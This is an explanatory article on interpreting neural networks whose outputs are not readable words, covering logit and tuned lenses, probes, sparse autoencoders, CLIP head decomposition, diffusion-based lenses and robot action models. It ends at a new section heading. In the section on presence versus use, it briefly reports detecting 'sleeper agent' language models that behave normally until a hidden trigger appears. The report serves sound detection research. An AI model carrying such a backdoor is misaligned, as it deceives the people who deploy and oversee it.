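# Interpreting models whose outputs are not human-readable tokens

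## Reading a model through its vocabulary, and models that have none

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network converts an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a frame from a robot's camera, into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and computes its output from the last of them. The list of numbers at one layer and position, for one input, is an *activation*. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers stand for, and a person learns almost nothing by looking at them directly. Interpreting an activation means mapping it onto things a person can inspect, such as words, pictures, physical quantities or pieces of behaviour. The set of such things is the *readout space*.

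Language models have a built-in readout space, because their last step converts an activation into scores for words. Many other AI systems have no such step. An image encoder outputs a vector and a robot policy outputs motor commands, so anyone interpreting their internals has to find a substitute for the words.

### From activation to words

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and at each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it on:

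$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the current token's identity. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a fixed output matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

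The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, applies this last step too early on purpose. It takes the activation from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The output $p_\ell$ is a distribution over the vocabulary, and a person can read its top entries as a short list of words. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the formula amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero.

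A toy model with a vocabulary of three words, *Paris*, *Rome* and *the*, and activations of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the rows of $W_U$ be (1, 2) for *Paris*, (1, 1) for *Rome* and (2, −1) for *the*, and let the normalisation divide an activation by its root mean square. The prompt is "The capital city of France is". Suppose the activation halfway through the model is (7, 1). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalised activation is (1.4, 0.2). Multiplying by each row gives scores of 1.8 for *Paris*, 1.6 for *Rome* and 2.6 for *the*, which the softmax converts to about 25, 20 and 55 percent. The later layers then add (−6, 6), so the final activation is (1, 7). The same steps now give scores of 3.0, 1.6 and −1.0, or about 79, 19 and 1 percent. The most probable word has changed from *the*, which could follow almost anything, to the correct answer, *Paris*.

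The lens shows only information that directly affects the choice of a word. Suppose the toy activation had a third number that recorded whether the prompt contains French, and every row of $W_U$ had a zero in that place. Changing this number would not change the readout, apart from the rescaling, even though later layers might depend on it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give a realistic example. A model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food" may well encode that the input contains French, but a projection onto the vocabulary is unlikely to reveal it. A high rank in the middle of the network also does not determine the final output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

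### Distortion in the early layers

The toy example assumed that the halfway activation and the final one use the same coordinates. In real models this is only roughly true, and least true in layers far from the output. Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model. They averaged the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution over many texts, then computed the divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and its 12-billion-parameter relative. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

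Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, fits a small correction for each layer before applying the output step:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the frozen model's final distribution, which sharply reduces the bias. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the corrected lens depends on the same directions in the activations as the model does. In a 410-million-parameter model, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output at layer 18, removed the same directions from the model's activations, and compared the two effects, which had a rank correlation of 0.89.

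Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a correction fitted to the model's final answer can hide intermediate steps, because it pulls every layer's readout towards the words the model is about to produce. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this with the newer *Jacobian lens*, which replaces the fitted correction with a matrix $J_\ell$. This matrix measures how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ shifts the final activation at the same and all later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. Even the Jacobian lens yields mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The built-in vocabulary is therefore an imperfect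 instrument even in the models that suit it best, so a substitute should not have to be perfect either.

### Why a vocabulary is a good readout

The main advantage of the vocabulary is that the model already uses it. Training on a great deal of text adjusted $W_U$ and the layers below it together so that the final activation would yield the right word. A researcher can apply $W_U$ to activations from other layers without adding a dictionary of her own, and there is at least some reason to expect layers near the final one to use similar coordinates.

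The entries are also words, which people can read. If the top tokens for an activation are *pancakes*, *coffee* and *bread*, a reader can guess that the activation relates to breakfast. Rai and colleagues describe this kind of inspection as the usual procedure.

Checking the guess also takes little effort. One can collect thousands of sentences, see which of them produce the same activation pattern, and ask a second language model to propose and test a description. Rai and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons correlated strongly with those of human labellers. Checking takes far more effort for robot policies. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, argue that a changed motor command could be noise or could matter a great deal, and that the only way to find out is a *closed-loop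 rollout*, a full run in which each action changes what the robot sees next. The experiments in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) took more than 420,000 such rollouts across six robot policies.

### Models with other outputs

Image and video encoders turn a picture or a clip into vectors for other systems to use. The common design, the vision transformer, cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, but there is no fixed list of possible patches. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), who present *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying such models, describe a basic difference from language: the input is continuous, and training does not involve predicting a next token. Training may instead involve matching images to captions, as in CLIP, or producing similar outputs for different views of one image, as in DINO. CLIP has a companion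 text encoder whose vectors occupy the same space, while DINO is trained without text.

A *vision-language model* attaches an image encoder to a language model. Image patches pass through the language model's layers, so the logit lens can be applied to them. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches from a photographed plate decode to nothing sensible in early layers, but from the middle layers on they decode to *plate*, *white* and *round*. These words come from the language model's output matrix, which an encoder alone doesn't have.

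A text embedding model compresses a whole sentence or document into one vector, called an *embedding*. Search engines compare these vectors to find texts with similar meaning. Nothing in the model converts the vector back into text.

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, often given an agent's actions. Many world models represent the situation as an internal vector, the *latent state*. They compute the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action, then repeat the process to predict further ahead, without needing to render the future scene. A planner can compare these predicted states with a goal. To a person, they are as opaque as any other activation, and they also describe something that has not happened yet.

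The last kind is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations, so that it takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and outputs commands for the robot's arm. A VLA therefore inherits the vision-language model's vocabulary, although it is trained to output commands rather than text.

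### Motor commands as tokens or as continuous chunks

VLAs produce their commands in two main ways, and the choice determines what there is to read.

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, outputs actions as tokens. Its developers started from the language model Llama 2 and trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Each action has seven components: a displacement of the gripper along three axes, a rotation about three axes, and the opening or closing of the gripper. For each component, the developers ignored the most extreme one percent of training values at each end and divided the remaining range into 256 equal bins. If the range for sideways movement were −2 to 2 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide, and a move of one centimetre would fall in bin 192. The model outputs each action as seven bin numbers in a row.

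Since Llama's tokenizer reserved room for only 100 new tokens, the developers overwrote the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary with the bins. OpenVLA therefore still has an ordinary output matrix, with nearly all rows belonging to words, but training scored it only on the action tokens. The logit lens is mathematically straightforward to apply, but researchers disagree about whether the words it returns still mean anything. Other schemes produce tokens that are even harder to read. As *SA-VLA* (2026) summarises it, the FAST tokenizer converts a stretch of movement into frequencies, as audio compression does with sound, and packs these into discrete tokens, so one token need not correspond to a movement along any one axis.

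π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, sends its motor commands around the vocabulary altogether. It has two parts. A vision-language model of about three billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller transformer, the *action expert*, draws on the first part's activations and produces continuous numbers. *π0* (2024) introduced this arrangement for an earlier model. In *π0.5* (2025) information flows one way only: the action expert has access to the vision-language part's activations, and nothing flows back.

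The expert outputs a *chunk* of 50 successive actions at once. With seven numbers per action, as in the version that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* examined, that makes 350 numbers. The method is *flow matching*. During training the developers take a demonstrated chunk $A$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

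and train the expert to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and takes several small steps in the predicted direction until it reaches a clean chunk at $\tau = 1$. Every step requires a fresh pass through the expert, a cost that *DriftingVLA* (2026) sets out to remove. For the interpreter it means that an activation in the expert belongs to a denoising step as well as to a layer and a position, and that at no point does a list of candidates exist from which the expert picks one.

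One model can use both designs. In the later version described in *π\*0.6* (2025), the action expert, which has 860 million parameters, still produces the continuous commands. During training, the vision-language part also learns to predict FAST tokens that encode the same movements, but the expert does not receive those tokens.

### Probes, learned dictionaries and interventions

When a model has no output vocabulary, researchers rely on a handful of general tools, nearly all first developed on language or image models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Researchers use both on every kind of model.

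A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from frozen activations. In the linear case

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $g$ does nothing if the quantity is a number, such as the speed of a gripper, and is a softmax if it is a category, such as "holding an object". The researcher has to choose the quantity in advance and have labels for it. A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by its own efforts, so a standard safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report the difference between the two accuracies.

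A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. The idea behind it is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, and so stores them as overlapping directions. The SAE tries to pull them apart. Its encoder maps an activation $h$ to a longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

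The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of $z$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so that only a few entries of $z$ differ from zero for any one input. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps just the $k$ largest entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, a *feature*, and the corresponding entry of $z$ records how strongly that feature is active. The columns together form a dictionary that may be very large: Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs that expand CLIP's 768 numbers into 49,152 features. They also found that settings from language do not simply carry over. An SAE on the small language model GPT-2 typically activates between 12 and 74 features per token, whereas theirs needed more than 500 per image patch to reconstruct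 CLIP's activations comparably well. Why is still unclear; they suggest that images may simply be denser in information, or that training methods tuned on text serve images badly.

The features an SAE learns come without labels, so a researcher names each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This is quick with sentences, slower with images, and slower still with robot video.

Probes and SAEs both observe. An *intervention* changes an activation during a run and records what happens to the output. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction $d$, so that $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ may come from a probe, from the average difference between two groups of inputs, or from an SAE. With an SAE one can also scale a feature that is already active. To multiply feature $i$ by a factor $s$, Jin and colleagues add only the resulting change,

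$$h' = h + (s-1)\,z_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's column in the decoder. With $s = 0$ the feature disappears, with $s = 2$ it doubles, and whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher can store a language model's activations on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", then rerun the France prompt with one activation from the Italy run inserted. If the answer shifts from *Paris* towards *Rome*, the replaced activation mattered for the answer. Patching from the France run into the Italy run tests whether a single activation is enough to produce *Paris*. Researchers prefer activations from real runs to zeros or random noise because an artificial value may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, in which case a failure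 would prove little.

### Present, used, understood

In any readout space, a result can bear on three separate questions: whether the information is present in the activation, whether the model uses it, and whether a person can understand the readout. Published claims often conflate these questions, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

Probes and lenses test whether information is present in a model's activations. If a simple probe predicts an object's position from an activation, and does much better than the same probe trained on random labels, the position can be recovered from that activation. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too simple for the form in which the network stores it. For some purposes, knowing that information is present is enough. Detecting when a backdoor has been triggered, for example, may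 not require knowing how the backdoor works. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A detector built only from the average difference between the activations for a few contrasting question-and-answer pairs separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

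Use is a causal matter, and it takes an intervention. In the toy model the second number of the activation distinguishes the answer from the generic guess. Setting it to zero in the final activation turns (1, 7) into (1, 0), and the probability of *the* climbs back from 1 to about 67 percent, so the output does depend on it. *Amnesic probing* does the same in a real network: it takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and removes it,

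$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and then measures how the model's behaviour changes. A clear drop in performance is evidence of use, provided the removal did not damage something else along the way. No change is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Whether information can be read from a model's activations is a separate question from whether the model uses it. *Encoded but Unused* examines errors of vision-language models, where the activations may contain the correct visual fact even though the model answers wrongly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents the reverse in language models, with directions that push a model towards performing a task although the logit lens does not decode the right answer from its activations. Failing to decode information is therefore poor evidence that it is absent,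 even in a model with a vocabulary.

Whether a person can understand the result depends partly on the person. Barez and colleagues list human interpretability as a criterion separate from causal validity, and note that an explanation which satisfies interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where the model operates. The meaning of a probe for gripper speed is known in advance because the researcher chose the quantity, but the probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. An SAE can find things nobody anticipated, but it may also find a feature that reliably changes what a robot does and that no one who watches the video can describe.

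## CLIP's image encoder, read in words and in pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the easiest vision model to interpret in words because its image and text encoders share an embedding space. Its training set contained 400 million captioned images, according to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024).

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for image $i$ is

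$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

and each caption has a matching term with the roles swapped. Training therefore raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference counts. With $\tau = 0.01$, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to another favours its own by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

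To classify a photograph, a user encodes one sentence per class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because nobody has to train a classifier for those classes. The sentence vectors act like the rows of a language model's output matrix $W_U$, except that the user determines them by writing the sentences.

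### The image vector as a sum

We can interpret the encoder's output by comparing its final vector with sentences. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) extends this comparison to the parts of the network that produce that vector.

CLIP's vision transformer has one position, the *class token*, that belongs to no image patch. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ maps the class token's activation into the shared space. Each layer updates the residual stream in two stages. *Attention* moves information between positions, through several *heads* that work in parallel, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Since every update is an addition, the image vector $v$ is a sum:

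$$v = P h_0 + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{att}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{mlp}_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the class token's starting value, and $\mathrm{att}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{mlp}_\ell$ are the two updates that layer $\ell$ makes to it.

The attention terms split further. Head $h$ in layer $\ell$ multiplies the activation $z_i$ at each position by its own matrix $W^{\ell,h}$ and takes a weighted average, with weights $p_i^{\ell,h}$ that add up to 1. The contribution of one patch through one head is then

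$$c_{i,\ell,h} = p_i^{\ell,h}\,P\,W^{\ell,h} z_i .$$

Adding these terms over all patches gives the head's total contribution, and adding them over all layers and heads gives the patch's total contribution. To keep the sum exact despite the normalisation before $P$, Gandelsman and colleagues take the normalisation's scaling factor from the actual run and fold it into $P$.

All these terms lie in the shared space, so we can compare a caption's vector $t$ with any of them. The dot product $\langle t, v\rangle$ is the sum of $t$'s dot products with the individual terms. For the caption "a dog on a beach", we can calculate how much each head and each patch added to the match.

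Most terms have little effect on accuracy. *Mean-ablation* tests this by replacing a term with its average over many images, which removes whatever is specific to the current image. In ViT-L, a 24-layer version of CLIP, mean-ablating all the MLP terms lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Mean-ablating the attention terms of the early layers also had little effect, but doing the same to the last four layers lowered accuracy drastically. Each layer has 16 heads, which left 64 heads to explain.

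### Finding sentences for each head

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan that produces a list of text descriptions for a head. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions from ChatGPT and the head's contributions to the representations of a large set of images. For each description, it computes the dot product with every contribution and measures how much the result varies across images. The description with the largest variance goes first on the list. The algorithm then removes that description's direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats the process to find the next one.

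The subtraction keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains *red* at (1, 0), *scarlet* at (0.9, 0.4) and *round* at (0, 1). The contributions' dot products with these words have variances of 4.5, about 3.7 and 0.5, so *red* is chosen first. Subtracting the component along *red* leaves *scarlet* at (0, 0.4), with a variance of 0.08, so *round* is chosen second.

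Some of the lists for ViT-L centre on one property:

| Head | Two of the top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" | places |
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch"; "An isosceles triangle" | shapes |
| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter F" | letters |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" | colours |
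| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects"; "Image with four people" | counting |
| Layer 20, head 2 | "Image of a police car"; "Picture taken in Laos" | unclear |

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads, like the one in the last row, show no single property. Such a head may have no coherent role, a role that appears only in combination with other heads, or a role that no description in the pool expresses.

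As a check, they replaced each of the 64 contributions with its projection onto 60 descriptions and set everything else to its average. Accuracy was 72.77 percent, close to the original. This is limited evidence for the labels, because a head in this model can write in at most 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 vectors would cover most of them. The better evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list size, including ten.

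The split by patches gives a separate check. In a photograph of Paris, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" through one of the place heads. Gandelsman and colleagues used maps of patch contributions to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They classified 75.2 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 percent for the best earlier method they tested.

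### Removing a misleading cue

If a head's label is right, removing the head should have a predictable effect. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP relies partly on the background, and ViT-L correctly classified only 47.7 percent of land birds over water, its worst group. Gandelsman and colleagues read through the heads' descriptions, picked out the heads for places and locations, and mean-ablated them. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 72.9 percent, while accuracy on water birds over water fell only from 93.1 to 92.1 percent. Ablating ten random heads raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7 percent in the best of five trials, so part of the gain did not depend on the labels. In ViT-H, the largest model they tested, worst-group accuracy rose much less, from 37.2 to 43.3 percent.

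Others have since repeated the experiment and found smaller gains. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, measured a rise from 47.9 to 68.0 percent when they set the same kind of heads to zero. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, measured a rise from 44.5 to 61.8 percent. They also tried the edit on CounterAnimal, which tests 45 classes of animals in unfamiliar surroundings, and ViT-L's accuracy fell from 66.1 to 62.5 percent.

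Yeo and colleagues offer an explanation for why labels can mislead here. They compared the heads that drove CLIP's wrong answers on birds against mismatched backgrounds with the heads that drove its right ones, and found heads that link a background with a type of bird. Other heads encode the background itself, and removing those damaged CLIP's ability to name the background far more than removing the linking heads did. TextSpan's descriptions do not distinguish the two kinds, so a person reading "Tranquil boating on a lake" may remove knowledge of lakes when the problem is the link between lakes and ducks. They also found that summarising the lists of descriptions by hand was often inconclusive. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT for this step, which saves labour but does not resolve the ambiguity.

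The head roles have held up better. Gentile and colleagues arrived at the same roles as TextSpan without using any images. They factorised each head's matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength, and described each output direction with a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of common concepts. In the same ViT-L model, TextSpan had found seasons in layer 22, head 7, and the phrases for the strongest direction in that head's matrix were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For layer 20, head 4, TextSpan had listed pairs and trios of subjects, and the new method produced "two girls" and "doublepack". Removing single background directions also worked better than removing whole heads, bringing accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 70.6 percent. However, even 50 phrases could not fully reconstruct every direction, and Gentile and colleagues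 suspect that the remainder has no meaning a person could name.

A causal test supports the role of the letter heads. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Liu, Ye and colleagues (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026) trained a sparse dictionary for each head and looked at which images activated each feature. Some features responded to images that look alike, such as Siamese cats. Others responded to images that shared only similar printed words. Individual heads consisted overwhelmingly of one type of feature or the other. In the heads for printed words, they moved attention from the image patches to the class token. Across five versions of CLIP, accuracy on pictures with misleading words improved by up to 46.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1 percent.

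Models other than CLIP also show evidence of specialised heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) selected heads in LLaVA, a vision-language model, by how well text directions explained their activations. Intervening on a small set of these heads significantly disrupted image classification.

The 2023 finding that the MLPs add almost nothing to the image vector directly needed correction, because their neurons also affect what later attention heads pass on. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt traced this indirect effect. In a smaller model, replacing the indirect effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 percent. Ordinary ablation of the same neurons left it at 52.3 percent, because later parts of the network compensated. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images,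 and the text descriptions of a single neuron often covered unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassifies. A list of head roles therefore describes the last step of the computation, and much of what feeds into that step is less tidy.

### Limits of the text readout

TextSpan can only return descriptions from its pool. If a head responded to a texture without an English name, TextSpan would return the nearest descriptions in the pool, and the list would look no different from a correct one. The method also depends on CLIP's shared space for images and text, so an encoder trained without captions first needs a learned map into that space.

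Even in CLIP, the space is shared only in a limited sense. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions. The usual measure of this *modality gap* is the distance between the two averages,

$$\Delta = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} t_i \Big\rVert ,$$

where $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the vectors of image $i$ and its caption. In four models trained from scratch with vectors of 64 to 512 numbers, the distance stayed between 0.34 and 0.35.

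The loss function permits such a gap. In the earlier example, a similarity of 0.30 was enough to make the right caption 22,000 times as likely as its rival, although the image and caption vectors were more than 70 degrees apart. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that the loss never compares images with images or captions with captions. Two captions that fit a picture equally well can therefore lie far from each other. *It's Not a Modality Gap* attributes the gap to using the contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space, where the vectors end up filling only a small part of the space.

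The gap's effect depends on the readout. TextSpan is less affected because it ranks descriptions by variance, which doesn't change when the same offset is added to every image's contribution. Comparing a single direction with sentences is more vulnerable, and Gentile and colleagues correct for the gap first. Closing the gap wouldn't solve everything, though. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly narrowed as the text encoders grew, but classification accuracy did not follow the same pattern.

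*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP also has trouble telling a red cube and a blue ball from a blue cube and a red ball when it compares a picture with a caption, even though each encoder keeps the two apart. Reading the image encoder through captions therefore has the same weakness.

### From a vector to a picture

Pictures can show what a CLIP image vector contains without a list of sentences. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a *diffusion model* to produce images from these vectors. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so one vector can yield many images, depending on the noise. Ramesh and colleagues inferred that the vector contains only what stays the same across those images. For example, variations on a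 surrealist painting with a clock kept the clock and the style but changed minor details.

The two readouts can give different results for the same vector. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a label that read "iPod". When CLIP ranked three captions for the photograph, it assigned 99.98 percent to *iPod* and 0.02 percent to *Granny Smith*. The generator, given the same vector, repeatedly produced apples and never an iPod. The vector evidently retained the apple's appearance, although the caption scores barely reflected it.

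Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, turned this kind of generator into a counterpart of the logit lens. They studied the text encoders of image generators, which convert a prompt into the activations that guide the diffusion model. The method takes the activations after layer $\ell$, applies the encoder's final normalisation and passes the result to the generator:

$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

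In the text encoder of Deep Floyd, an open image generator, the prompt "A cow" produced an image of a cow by layer 8, but "A pink snail and an orange donut" produced a correct image only at layer 24. When the final image was wrong on simple prompts about coloured objects and spatial relations, an earlier layer had produced a correct one about 80 percent of the time.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, applied the Diffusion Lens to CLIP ViT-bigG/14, an image encoder with 48 layers of 16 heads each. They chose it because the open image generator Kandinsky 2.2 already accepts its vectors. They tested eight images from ImageNet. When they applied the lens to the residual stream, the generated pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30.

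It mostly failed on single heads. A few heads in the last layers gave recognisable results, including one that produced something like a snake. Many others produced nearly identical pictures that had little relation to the input or to the pictures from the residual stream.

The text readout can be applied to each part of an image vector separately, because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. A diffusion model lacks this property, and it was trained on complete image vectors, which a single head's output does not resemble. If a head also writes the same large component for every image, that component will dominate its output. For example, if a head outputs (10, 1) for a snake and (10, −1) for a cup, the two vectors are only about 11 degrees apart, and the diffusion model would generate nearly the same image for both.

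### The Diffusion Steering Lens

Takatsuki and colleagues' remedy is to leave the head's output inside a full run and amplify what is specific to the image. The encoder runs once on the real image and once on random noise. Let $x$ be the head's output in the first run and $x^*$ its output in the second. In the noise run, they replace $x^*$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100 .$$

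The later layers would normally react to this change, and the picture would show their reactions too. To prevent this, the method freezes every later head and MLP, so each contributes exactly what it did in the noise run. The final vector then goes to the generator.

The arithmetic shows what this achieves. If $r^*$ is the final residual stream of the noise run, the altered run ends with

$$r = r^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*) .$$

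In the toy case, let the head output (10, 0) for noise and let $r^*$ be (20, 0). The snake now gives (20, 100) and the cup (20, −100), which point in nearly opposite directions. With $\alpha = 1$ they would be (20, 1) and (20, −1), so the generator would receive nearly the same input for both. Takatsuki and colleagues found that low coefficients gave noisy pictures and that results became stable above about 10.

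After normalisation, a head that contributes very little can produce as vivid a picture as one that contributes a great deal, so the lens indicates what a head adds but not how much. The freezing also excludes any effect the head has through later layers, so the lens, like the text decomposition, captures only direct effects.

With the new lens, heads as early as layer 36 produced pictures that resembled the input. Takatsuki and colleagues tested in two ways whether such pictures reflect what the heads do. In one experiment, they removed heads one at a time and measured how much the encoder's output changed. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, though this relationship was weaker for the plain Diffusion Lens. They attributed exceptions to other parts of the network compensating for the missing head.

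In the other experiment, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object, such as a flower, over each ImageNet picture. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the main subject of each head's picture was clearly that object, then removed the heads with a "yes", starting from the last layer. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original picture, almost as far as a search that chose heads by directly measuring the effect of removing them. Removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers had less effect, but this comparison somewhat favours the method because the random heads came only from those with a "no". With eight images and one encoder, the experiments support the idea that the heads' pictures track direct effects, but they cannot establish how often a picture is misleading.

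### What the generator adds

A diffusion model trained on photographs tends to produce a plausible scene from any vector it receives. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can introduce artefacts and that steering may change the content it is meant to reveal. An amplified vector may also lie far from that of any real image, and so outside the range the generator was trained on.

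The generator's share of a picture can be large, as work in neuroscience shows. Neuroscientists feed brain recordings to diffusion models to reconstruct what a person was looking at. *BrainBits* (2024) restricted how much of the recording reached the generator and found that impressive pictures needed relatively little of it, as many of the details came from the diffusion model. It recommends reporting how well the generator does without any real signal, and the same baseline would suit the steering lens. Drawing several samples, as Ramesh and colleagues did, exposes details that vary at random, but not those that the generator adds every time.

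Reconstructing images from CLIP features without a trained generator is unreliable. *Readout Representation* (2025) searched directly for images whose CLIP features matched a given set, using an untrained network to keep them image-like, but the result was often a single flat colour.

A compromise is to train a simpler network to reverse the encoder. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) did this for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, using 115,000 photographs and a loss that only penalises differences from the original pixels. This loss discourages invented detail because it penalises a wrong guess more than a blur. The network reconstructed images from the features of all patches rather than one vector for the whole image. It recovered significantly more from SigLIP2, whose training adds captioning and image-based tasks, than from the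 original SigLIP, which learned only to match images with text. Each encoder still needs its own reconstruction network.

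## Vision encoders trained without text, read through language

CLIP was trained to represent images and captions in a shared vector space. DINO and its successor DINOv2, which learned from images alone, have no such space. To describe one of their activations in words, a researcher first has to train a map from the encoder's space into a space that contains text. The resulting description depends on the map and the text space as well as the encoder, and it is not obvious how much each contributes.

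### A separate map for each component

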